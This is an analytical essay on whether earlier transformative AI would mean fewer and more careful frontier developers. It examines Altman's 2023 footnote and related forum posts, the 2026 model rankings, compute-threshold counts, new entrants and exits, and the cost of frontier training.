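# How AI timelines affect who builds the first transformative AI, and how many build it

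## The claim that earlier AI means fewer and safer developers

AI timelines are estimates of how long it will be until artificial intelligence has transformative effects on the world. People who work on AI safety mostly discuss timelines in terms of preparation time. A later date looks better in that respect, because researchers have longer to learn how to control powerful systems and governments have longer to write rules. The date also affects who builds transformative AI. Organisations that already train the most capable models will probably build it if it arrives within a few years, but if it arrives in twenty years, the builders may be governments or companies that do not yet exist. Some people conclude that an early date partly makes up for the lost preparation time, because a few known and fairly careful companies could agree on safety measures more easily than the larger and more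 varied group that would exist later.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* describes how timelines are hard to compare because people set these thresholds in different places. Roughly, a short timeline is a few years and a long one is a decade or more.

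Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from about human level to far beyond it. A timeline is the time until that period starts, and takeoff speed is how quickly it passes, so the two can vary separately. For example, if AGI appeared in three years and then took another ten to become vastly superhuman, the timeline would be short and the takeoff slow.

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day. This training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, called training compute. A compute overhang is spare computing power that a developer could suddenly bring into use, causing a jump in capability. A ban on large training runs would create an overhang if chips kept getting better and cheaper during the ban, because the first company to resume could train a far larger model in a single step.

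### Where the claim comes from

In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a statement of the company's strategy. Altman wrote in a footnote that, of the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff, many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff were the safest. Short timelines seemed "more amenable to coordination" and likely to bring a slower takeoff, because less of a compute overhang would have built up.

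Altman did not spell out why coordination would be easier, but the same footnote contains part of an explanation. Altman counts it as one of the field's strokes of luck that AGI seems to need huge amounts of compute, so the world will know who is working on it. That is a reason to think rivals could identify one another, but not that there would be few of them. Altman expected that the leading efforts would probably have to slow down together at critical junctures, and suggested that at some point they might agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used for new models.

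Two months earlier, the forum post *AGI Timelines in Governance* (simeon_c, 2022) had already argued that the date of AGI affects who builds it, so the claim did not begin as a defence of OpenAI. The post compared a world where AGI arrives before 2030 with one where it arrives later, and gave one person's rough guesses at the probability of each difference. simeon_c thought AGI before 2030 would come from an organisation already trying to build it (85%), because a newcomer could hardly assemble the necessary expertise in a few years. If AGI came later, more companies would be in the race (90%), some governments would have joined (80%), and China would be more likely to lead than before 2030 (85%). simeon_c estimated that fewer than 15 companies were then working towards AGI, and thought more than 50 plausible by 2030.

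*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* (2023) gives the reasons that Altman left out. Its two writers, both from outside OpenAI, offered them as a charitable guess at the company's thinking, and neither fully believed the conclusion. They observed that only a handful of companies worked at the frontier, and that the number could grow if commercial incentives strengthened, barriers to entry fell, followers caught up, or staff left to found their own companies. The frontier companies were all Western, and the writers expected agreement between Chinese and Western companies to be harder, for cultural and national security reasons. Most of the frontier companies accepted that AI carried risks and supported safety work. Development also took so much compute that outsiders could see who was doing it, though that might stop being true over a long enough period.

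They made the point about caution tentatively, calling it "at least plausible" that the current companies were unusually careful. In a footnote, they acknowledged that later companies might not be worse if understanding of AI risk spread widely in the meantime.

In this reconstruction, coordination matters because it lets companies move slowly through takeoff. When a safety test reveals a dangerous capability, the leading companies agree to slow down, and they use the time either to arrange a longer slowdown or to make their systems safe. The two writers conceded that a long timeline followed by an equally slow takeoff would be better still, but they doubted it was as easy to get, since the people who would have to agree on the slowdown would by then be harder to bring together. They also noted that a slow takeoff gives followers time to catch up, so more organisations end up with powerful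 models than if one company had leapt ahead. The short timeline that Altman also prefers only partly offsets this increase.

*Are short timelines actually bad?*, a forum post from the same year, puts more weight on which developers are in front. Its author suggested that China might have been a bigger player if the boom in language models had come ten years later, and thought that agreement between countries is much harder to reach than agreement within one. The author also thought it lucky that the dominant companies respected safety as much as they did, and hoped that their restraint (OpenAI was then holding back GPT-4) would make it easier to shame reckless rivals. One reader replied that the point about China matters if the alternative is AGI in thirty years, but much less if the alternative is ten. A more recent forecast, in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*,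 is consistent with that reply. It estimates that China and the United States are about equally likely to lead if full automation of AI research comes as late as 2045.

Someone can share Altman's preference without holding any view about developers. *Steelmanning OpenAI's short timelines slow takeoff goal* defends it on hardware grounds alone. It argues that most useful safety research will happen in the last few years before AGI, whenever those years come, while the hardware overhang only grows. A reader could accept this argument and reject all the claims about coordination, or the reverse.

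### The argument in steps

The claim about developers can be written as five steps.

1. The longer transformative AI takes to arrive, the more organisations will be at the frontier when it does. (Number)
2. The longer it takes, the more the members of that group will differ from today's, as new companies, Chinese companies and governments join the present leaders or displace them. (Identity)
3. A larger group finds it harder to agree on safety measures and to keep to them. (Number)
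4. The newcomers will be less careful than today's leaders. (Identity)
5. So, in this one respect, an early date is safer than a late one.

The number of developers and how careful they are can change independently. A careless company could replace a careful one while the total stays at five. Or the number could double because safety researchers left to found new companies, which might make the group more careful on average but still make an agreement harder to reach.

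The worry about China in the 2023 posts is largely that American and Chinese developers would find it hard to agree with each other, however many there were and however careful each was. A single Chinese company catching up with the leaders could hurt the chances of an agreement more than three additional companies in California would. Who the developers are therefore affects coordination directly, and good evidence that Chinese developers take safety seriously would address only part of the worry.

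The claim also rests on an unstated assumption that developers can see what the others are doing. An agreement to slow down is worth little if one party can train a powerful model in secret. Secrecy is difficult at present because training such a model takes vast amounts of compute. But algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach a given capability, so an agreement could weaken over time even if no new developers joined the frontier.

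This conclusion covers only one effect of earlier AI, which also has large disadvantages. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2023) illustrated them with forecasts from the prediction site Metaculus, where the expected date for superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031. Alexander suspected that the forecast had moved too far. Taken at face value, it cut the time left for alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, from twenty years to eight. The earlier date would be safer overall only if having fewer, more careful developers reduced risk more than those twelve extra years of research would.

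An early date can also make coordination harder, because agreements take time to negotiate, and so do the laws that might back them. simeon_c thought it 70% likely that national policy would have no strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030, because governments move slowly and advocates usually need years to shift them, and warned for similar reasons against relying on large coordination efforts under short timelines. Fewer parties would have to agree, but they would have less time and less help from national policy. None of the five steps accounts for this, and I think the third step can be true even if an early date makes agreement less likely.

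### Learning that AI is near, and bringing it nearer

If the first four steps hold, a forecaster who learns that transformative AI will arrive in four years rather than twelve should expect fewer and more familiar developers, and can lower their estimate of one part of the risk. But the forecaster has only learned the date, whereas a company that speeds up its work to bring the date forward is changing it, and may also change how many developers there are and who they are.

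Whether earlier AI means fewer developers depends on what draws newcomers in. Some causes depend on the passage of time, since chips get cheaper each year and a government programme takes time to set up whatever the leading companies do. Others depend on progress in the technology, as when investors see what a new model can do and fund a competitor.

Whether earlier AI means fewer developers depends on what leads new ones to join. Suppose there are five frontier developers now and one more joins every two years. There will be seven in four years and eleven in twelve, so a company that brings transformative AI forward from twelve years away to four keeps the number at seven. But if one more joins each time the leaders release a new generation of models, and transformative AI is six generations away, there will be eleven developers when it arrives, however quickly the generations pass. In that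 case, bringing the date forward doesn't reduce the number of developers, and it leaves eight fewer years to prepare.

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* lists commercial incentives as one cause of the field's growth, and these seem to increase mostly as the technology advances. The little history available in 2023 points the same way. Alexander wrote that DeepMind, now part of Google, had believed it was establishing a lead, but OpenAI caught up. Within a few months of OpenAI's own advance in language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones, and after OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E, small startups soon brought out Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. In Alexander's view, this research had moved everyone forward together and used up time for no benefit. These few cases don't show how many of the companies would have got there anyway, but they don't support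 the idea that a leader keeps the field small by moving faster.

A narrower argument for speed, which Alexander described and then rejected, is that careful companies should move fast enough to stay ahead of careless ones. If the careful companies have a two-year lead and slow down now, they spend those two years studying weak systems. If they instead slow down just before dangerous systems appear, they spend the two years studying the systems that matter. The benefit comes from their lead over their rivals, and earlier AI for everyone is a side effect of keeping that lead. Alexander doubted that the lead would last until the critical moment, and that the companies would then give it up when they could be using it to sell products.

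Some of the people who made the original argument did not conclude that AI progress should be sped up. *Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agreed with Altman about the safest of the four futures and leaned towards thinking that founding OpenAI had been good. But it favoured slowing progress in 2023, on the view that takeoff had already begun and the present was therefore the period worth lengthening. simeon_c used the expected differences between early and late AGI only to choose among strategies, arguing that if AGI is near, it makes sense to concentrate on persuading the few existing companies to take security seriously.

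A reader of the two writers' reconstruction made the related point that nobody can simply choose a slow takeoff. The reader argued that the technology mostly determines how fast takeoff goes, and that a company can mainly just bring the date forward somewhat. The reply was largely in agreement. This is awkward for a company, because it can most directly change the date, but the benefits that are supposed to justify an early date depend on the technology and on what other developers do.

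### Doubts about the company making the argument

Altman's later conduct gave critics a reason to question how seriously OpenAI held the view. By early 2024 he was seeking money for a large expansion of chip manufacturing, which would add to the world's supply of compute. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* (2024) argues that this plan conflicts with the concern about an overhang in the footnote, and does not discuss the coordination claim. The conflict is real, but it bears on Altman's sincerity and the hardware half of the reasoning, not on whether a smaller group coordinates better.

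Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety research group, saw a draft of Altman's statement and published line-by-line comments on it in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023). None of the comments addresses the remark about short timelines, but several are relevant to it. Soares wrote that the idea of AGI efforts slowing down together at critical junctures sounded nice in principle, but that OpenAI's plan was to keep deploying models and hope to learn something, which would not slow a fast takeoff by much. He praised OpenAI's promise to assist a rival in the late stages of development instead of racing it, and its decision to treat the risks as existential, but he strongly doubted that the company would live up to either.

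This is compatible with the fourth step, which only compares today's leaders with later ones, because the leaders could be careless and the newcomers worse. But if Soares was right that none of the leading organisations was on track to handle the problem, the comparison matters much less, because if AI came early, the work would fall to companies that were going to fail at it anyway. Soares also thought that if capabilities stopped advancing immediately, there would be many years' worth of alignment work to catch up on, much of it in understanding how existing models work. If so, the years before takeoff are worth far more than people who argue for an early date assume.

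## Which companies are at the frontier, and how the group has changed since 2022

Whether more time brings more frontier developers depends partly on how "frontier" is defined. In late 2026, three companies have a claim to the strongest public model, and about nine have models within roughly a year of the strongest. At least twelve have trained a model above the threshold at which EU law presumes systemic risk.

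The three at the top are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and each of them leads at least one ranking. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and combines the results into a single score, has Anthropic in front. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 comes first, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon third. The same Anthropic and OpenAI models top the capabilities index of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in the field, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

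Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis rank GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in eleven fields where they expect AI to matter most, such as chip design and cybersecurity. Google leads on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In the 16–22 November edition of *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Google holds the first three places, Meta the fourth, and Claude Fable 5.2 the seventh. Arena measures users' preferences, and it doesn't separate strong models well. For example, Fable 5.2 has the same score there as Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from the same company.

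Some commentators see only two companies in the race, but they disagree about which two. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called it a contest between Anthropic and OpenAI. A week later, Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, apparently meant Anthropic and Google. Pejic described OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap", where a company may have to raise money at a lower valuation than before. All the rankings leave out models that companies have built but not released, so the real order at the top could be different.

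### Companies close behind

The group just behind the leaders is harder to count, because it changes quickly and different tests show different gaps. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that the number of companies scoring above 50 on its index rose from two to six in six weeks. Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had reached that level. Z.ai, a Chinese company, joined them in mid-June. Three more followed in July: first SpaceX (which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in February), then Meta, then Moonshot, another Chinese company, whose Kimi K3 entered in third place. The best model scored 60, and the sixth-ranked company's best model scored 51.

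Google was not among the six. Four months later it had the third-best model on the same company's index and the best on Arena. Counting frontier companies by one month's scores would have excluded Google, which is now one of the three leaders. A company's resources and its record over several years are probably better guides to whether it belongs at the frontier.

In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests in its index with harder ones, and the scores spread out again. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. The best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) was 3 points behind the leader on the old version of the index and 12 behind on the new one. DeepSeek and Z.ai were 26 points behind, below Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 5.5. Some of the closeness in July therefore came from tests too easy to separate the best models.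 Even so, Moonshot had the best result on one of the nine tests in the revised index, and Meta had the best result on another.

Six more companies are plausibly within a year of the leaders. Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot have the strongest case, based on their July scores. On tests of hacking ability, Z.ai's latest model matches the best closed models from six or seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. DeepSeek ties with Z.ai on the harder October index, and Alibaba is only four points behind Moonshot's best model on Arena, where the top score is 1,527. Four of the six companies are Chinese, and Epoch AI estimates that the best Chinese model has trailed the best American one by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than fourteen. Other Chinese developers trail by more, so Alibaba and DeepSeek are the least certain members of the group.

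The French company Mistral is probably outside the frontier group. By February 2026 it was almost eighteen months behind. Its newest model, Mistral Large 4, is hard to place. It scored zero on Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, but so did Moonshot's Kimi K3. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power, had no model near the top of any of these rankings.

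| Cut-off | Developers that meet it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| First on at least one broad ranking, November 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | 3 |
| First on at least one of Artificial Analysis's nine tests, October 2026 | The same three, Meta, Moonshot | 5 |
| Within about a year of the strongest public model, late 2026 | The same five, SpaceX, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba | About 9 |
| Had trained a model above 10^25 operations by mid-2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Mistral, Z.ai, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Nvidia, Aramco | 12 |
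| Had trained a model above 10^26 operations by mid-2025 | xAI, probably Anthropic | 2 |

How many companies an agreement needs to include depends on how long it has to last. If the leaders want to stop for three months to fix a safety problem, they mainly need to worry about companies less than three months behind them. If they need a year, a company ten months behind can overtake them before they finish, so it has to take part too. In the argument for early AI, only a handful of companies have to agree, which fits a short slowdown better than a long one.

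### Counting by training compute

The last two rows of the table instead use a cut-off based on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators like this measure because they can apply it before anyone has tested the model. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, and the Biden administration's AI export rules used 10^26.

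A mid-2025 table from Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. They come from twelve developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them. Many of the compute figures are rough. Where a company had published too little to calculate compute directly, Epoch often estimated it from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Another 22 models might also exceed 10^25 FLOP.

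The list is a poor guide to who matters at the frontier. It includes the oil company Aramco, and Inflection, a start-up that had stopped competing at the frontier more than a year earlier. It omits DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had some of the best Chinese models at the time. A compute threshold identifies companies that have spent heavily on a single training run, but a company that trains more efficiently can have a better model and still fall below it.

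The threshold also becomes less demanding as the largest models grow. Epoch AI found that developers had trained only two models above an earlier threshold, 10^23 FLOP, in 2020, and that they released more than 40 in 2023 alone.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass the newer thresholds. They expect between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. These are 90% intervals, meaning that the true number should fall inside them nine times out of ten. But they expect only about 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, with a 90% interval of roughly 6 to 35. Their middle estimates for each year are:

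| Models | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ever released above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Total ever released above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New that year, within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The first two rows would rise even if nothing about the industry changed, because they are running totals. Five companies that each release three large models a year will have produced 60 after four years. The totals also rise faster over time because the threshold is fixed while compute grows. Kumar and Manning assume the compute used for AI will grow about fourfold each year, so a training run that only the richest developers can afford now will be affordable for many others in a few years.

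The third row stays flat because the line moves up with the largest model. Kumar and Manning first estimate how much compute the world will spend on training released models, then divide it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In that pattern, about 90% of training compute goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest. Suppose total training compute in a year is C, the largest run uses a share s of it, and the average model in the top group is 40% as big as the largest (a figure chosen here for illustration). The number of models in the top group is then

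0.9C ÷ (0.4 × sC) = 2.25 ÷ s

Total compute, C, cancels out. If it grows fourfold and the largest run grows by the same factor, the number of models that can be near the top stays the same. With s at 16%, about the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning use, the formula gives 14 models. If the largest run takes a bigger share, less compute is left for others, and the number falls.

The middle estimate in this row stays flat partly because Kumar and Manning draw s from the same range for every year from 2025 to 2028. Past counts give some independent support for a flat forecast. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023, with no steady rise. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against those four years and found every observed count inside their 90% intervals. But they had used data from the same years to set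 up the forecast, so this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

None of these figures is a count of developers. Fifteen models a year near the top could come from fifteen companies or from five companies with three models each. Kumar and Manning expect more developers to train at the largest scale, but this is an assumption they made when choosing the range for s, not a result of the forecast. They cite xAI, Mistral and Inflection as newcomers, but Inflection had already stopped competing, Mistral later fell well behind, and only xAI is still close to the frontier.

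A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. It projected more than 200 by the start of 2030, but that number could be anywhere from about 60 to more than 500, depending on investment and on how many developers keep up with the largest training runs.

Epoch also projected slow growth at the top, with 11 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run by 2030. That number falls to 3 in its cautious scenario, where only one or two developers keep paying for the largest runs, and rises to 56 in its most expansive one. Epoch left a forecast of the number of developers for future work. The total number of large models will almost certainly rise a great deal by 2030, but that is very little evidence of whether the number of companies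 at the frontier will rise too.

### Companies that joined since 2022

For most of the period since late 2022, one or two companies at a time have held the top of the Artificial Analysis index, and which companies held it has changed often. Using Epoch's data, the website Globaia counts twelve times that the highest score has passed from one company to another since GPT-4's release in March 2023.

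Anthropic is the most successful company founded by former staff of a leading developer. A group from OpenAI, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, started it in 2021 and raised $124 million that May. It released its first Claude model in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus a year later. Epoch believes Claude 3 Opus took about as much training compute as GPT-4. Epoch estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Parekh values the company at about $1.2 trillion.

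Later groups of departing staff have raised far more money at the start but have achieved less so far. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. It raised $1 billion that September and another $2 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion, but it has no model among the leaders in any of the rankings above. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines in February 2025 and raised $2 billion within five months. In November 2026 its Inkling 2 Mini scored 20 on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 60 for Gemini 4 Carbon. That score understates what the company could do, because Inkling 2 Mini is a small model, but it is far below the frontier.

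xAI got there much faster. Musk founded it in March 2023 and it released a first model, Grok-1, that November. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion in December. In February 2025, not quite two years after its founding, it released Grok-3, the first model that Epoch estimates to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. At an estimated 4.6 × 10^26, that was about seven times the figure for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which came out the same month. Musk could raise money on a scale that few founders can match, and the cost of training keeps most companies out. But xAI shows that a new company with enough money could buy the chips and hire the people it needed within two years.

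Two of the Chinese companies in the group of nine are equally young. Moonshot started in March 2023 and raised more than $1 billion in February 2024, in a round led by Alibaba. It reached third place on the Artificial Analysis index a little over three years after its founding. The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in July 2023 and paid for it from the fund's profits.

All three of these newcomers began within eight months of the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. This timing fits the idea that visible progress draws companies in more than the passage of time does. If so, the early arrival of transformative AI would do less to keep the field small. Three cases are too few to settle the question, and the founders may have had plans before ChatGPT came out. Still, the entrants that have stayed near the frontier did not arrive at a steady rate over the four years.

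### Companies that left, merged or started again

While these companies were joining, three well-funded start-ups dropped out within five months of each other in 2024. In each case, a larger company hired the founders and paid to license the start-up's technology without formally buying the firm.

- Inflection raised $1.3 billion in June 2023, and that November announced a model with 10^25 FLOP of training. Microsoft hired two of its founders and most of its staff in March 2024.
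- Adept, which was building software agents for office work, raised $350 million in March 2023. Amazon hired its chief executive and much of the team in June 2024.
- Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities, raised $150 million in March 2023. Google rehired its two founders, both former Google researchers, in August 2024.

These deals reduced the number of independent developers, though the expertise stayed in the industry. Microsoft and Amazon each gained experienced people who could later help them train their own frontier models, so one company's exit in 2024 could lead to another's entry in 2027. Google had also combined its two main AI groups, DeepMind and Google Brain, in April 2023, which reduced the total by one in any count that had treated them as separate competitors.

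Meta fell behind and then caught up again. Epoch estimates that its Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, used about as much training compute as OpenAI's best model at the time, but its successor, released in April 2025, was a disappointment. Two months later Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI, hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new AI laboratory, and began recruiting researchers from rivals. The restart took more than a year to show results. In February 2026 Meta was still more than nineteen months behind the frontier, but by July it was one of the six companies scoring above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index.

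SemiAnalysis then predicted that Meta would overtake Google within six months and that Google might fall out of the top group for good, according to 卜's Chinese news report *SemiAnalysis：Meta AI有望半年内超越谷歌*. SemiAnalysis reasoned that Meta's direction mattered more than its current scores, since Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. With about a month of the six left, Google is ahead of Meta on Arena and has one of the three strongest models on the Artificial Analysis index. A rich company that has fallen behind can evidently recover, so it is risky to leave Meta, Google or Amazon out of a count of frontier companies because of one weak year.

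### How the forecasts from 2022 have done

In December 2022, *AGI Timelines in Governance* gave an 85% chance that AGI before 2030 would come from one of the fewer than fifteen organisations then trying to build it. The post presented the ideas of Siméon Campos (simeon_c), which Amber Dawn Ace helped write up. Almost four years later, the forecast still looks likely to be right. All three current leaders existed in 2022, and they include the post's two favourites, OpenAI and DeepMind, which is now part of Google.

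The third leader is Anthropic, which the post did not mention. Campos and Ace thought one of the large American technology companies might win. They considered recently created laboratories, such as Adept, Inflection, Keen Technologies, Cohere and Character, the least likely winners. They were right to rank these five low, since three stopped competing in 2024 and the other two are not near the top of any ranking. But Anthropic, which was under two years old when they wrote, now leads the Artificial Analysis index and is tied with OpenAI at the top of Epoch's.

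Their forecast has held up better than their reason for favouring existing organisations. They thought a newcomer could hardly build up the expertise within a couple of years, but xAI roughly did. They partly anticipated this in a footnote to the post, where they noted that start-ups led by senior researchers from the top laboratories had the expertise to reach the state of the art in at least one area, but would mostly lack the money and compute. That describes Inflection and Adept well, while xAI was the exception because it had the money.

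It is too early to score the post's 90% forecast that more companies would be in the race after 2030. Whether the number has grown so far depends on how close to the lead a company must be to count. One or two companies led at a time in the years after 2022, and three have a claim to the lead now, which is at most a small increase. Of the nine companies within about a year of the leaders, three did not exist when the post came out, and all three have kept going while better-known start-ups folded. The post predicted that the main competitors before 2030 would be in the United States and Britain. Four of the nine are Chinese, but every model to lead Epoch's index since 2023 has been American.

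The suggestion that more than 50 companies might be in the race by 2030 looks too high if being in the race means being within a year of the frontier. The group would have to grow more than fivefold in about three years, and so far companies leaving it have partly offset those joining. The suggestion could easily prove right under a looser definition, such as having trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, because by 2030 such a model will be small by the leaders' standards. But most of those companies would have little effect on an agreement among the leaders to slow down for a few months.

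## How training costs limit the number of developers

Training a model to a given level of performance gets cheaper every year, so more developers can afford to do it. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program that could label the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test, with 93% accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. But training the best model of the year gets more expensive, which shuts developers out. The price of OpenAI's largest training run rose from about $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020 to a reported $100 million for GPT-4 in 2023.

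*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) collects these figures and explains how both trends can hold at once. In the paper's model, better chips provide more computing operations per dollar, and better algorithms produce more performance per operation. This has an *access effect*, because the price of a given level of performance falls and more developers can afford it. It also has a *performance effect*, because every developer, including the one with the largest budget, gets more performance for the same money.

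Suppose a large company, a mid-sized company and a university group all want a new capability that none of them can yet afford. As training gets cheaper, the large company can afford it first, then the mid-sized company, and eventually the university group. By then the large company has used the same improvements to train something better. It therefore tends to find new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Pilz and colleagues add that as more developers become able to build a dangerous model, coordination among them gets harder.

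This version of the model holds every budget constant, but the largest developers have raised their spending fastest, which widens their lead. They also share less about their models than they used to. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but published almost none of these details for GPT-4.

### When a smaller developer can catch up

The leader's advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now improves accuracy very little. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) derives the general condition under which the advantage shrinks. It compares a developer that spends the same amount every year with one whose spending grows exponentially. Better chips and algorithms increase both developers' effective compute, but the second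 developer's grows faster.

If the measure of performance has an upper limit, as a test marked out of 100 does, the two developers always converge eventually. If it has no limit, they converge only if performance grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. That is extremely slow, since squaring C adds only a fixed amount to log log C. If performance instead grows with log C, which is closer to what researchers usually find, the gap widens forever.

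Whether an ability meets this condition can depend on how people measure it. A coding model's success rate on one-hour tasks can't exceed 100%, so a cheap model will eventually do about as well as an expensive one. The length of task that a model can complete has no obvious limit, and the expensive model stays ahead on that measure. It also stays ahead on error rates. Under a standard scaling law, halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so a user who needs a tenfold lower error rate will keep paying for the largest model.

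Whether AI is transformative could depend on reaching a fixed level of ability or on being more capable than rivals. If it depends on a fixed level, followers will get there, and the important question is how long they take. But in a contest such as hacking against cyber-defence, each side's ability counts only relative to the other's, so the biggest spender could keep a decisive advantage long after everyone has passed that level.

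### What a place at the frontier costs

*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known estimate of frontier costs, but it is now out of date. The researchers studied 45 models that had been among the ten largest of their time. They found that the cost of chips and energy for the final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest runs would cost over $1 billion by 2027. For four models, they also included the cost of experiments and staff. Hardware made up 47–67% of the total, research staff 29–49%, and energy 2–6%.

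Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives a faster growth rate for training costs, 3.5-fold a year. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and AI chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. These figures are consistent, since 3.5 times the money at 1.49 times the performance per dollar buys about 5.2 times the compute.

According to the writer Dror Poleg, the most expensive training run in Epoch's database as of July 2026 cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4, which means the highest cost has roughly doubled each year. *The Intelligence Consolidation*, an essay on the economics of AI companies, puts GPT-4's cost at around $63 million, lower than the reported figure above. From that starting cost, the most expensive run would now cost about $600 million at Poleg's growth rate and about $4 billion at Epoch's. The $600 million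 figure is probably too low, because the database has cost estimates for only some models. Either way, the 2024 projection of a billion-dollar run by 2027 looks reasonable.

A frontier developer also pays for much more than the final training run. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 budget. It used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users, and most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments. A newcomer could skip some of those experiments if it already knew which methods worked.

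A new developer would need data centres. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build. If transformative AI is less than two years away, a company that hasn't started building can compete only by renting. In this respect, a very early date favours companies already at the frontier.

Developers don't have to find all this money themselves. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Investors then committed $34.5 billion of debt to buy Google's AI chips for it, and lent another $15.2 billion to build data centres. The chip supplier Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders charged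 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion, which also ranks behind the rest for repayment. A newcomer with no revenue and no supplier willing to cover lenders' losses would presumably pay a higher rate, if it could borrow at all.

### How much of the world's compute the leaders use

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five large developers were using in December 2025. It measures compute in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, and its totals cover research, training and serving users.

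| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100 equivalents) | 90% range | Share of OpenAI's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 100% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 91% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 68% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 57% |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 35% |

The five developers together used about 6 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates the world's working total at around 16 million, or 12 million if chips take longer to install than expected, so the five used between two-fifths and half of it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20%.

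Some frontier developers rent nearly all of their compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. This compute could support more frontier developers. A newcomer with enough money could rent what it needs, and Microsoft or Amazon could move some of their machines from customers' work to training.

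The share of compute available to other developers may shrink. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculated that if two companies that together held a fifth of the world's compute kept growing at these rates relative to the total, they would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% within five. Anthropic's spending on compute is now growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

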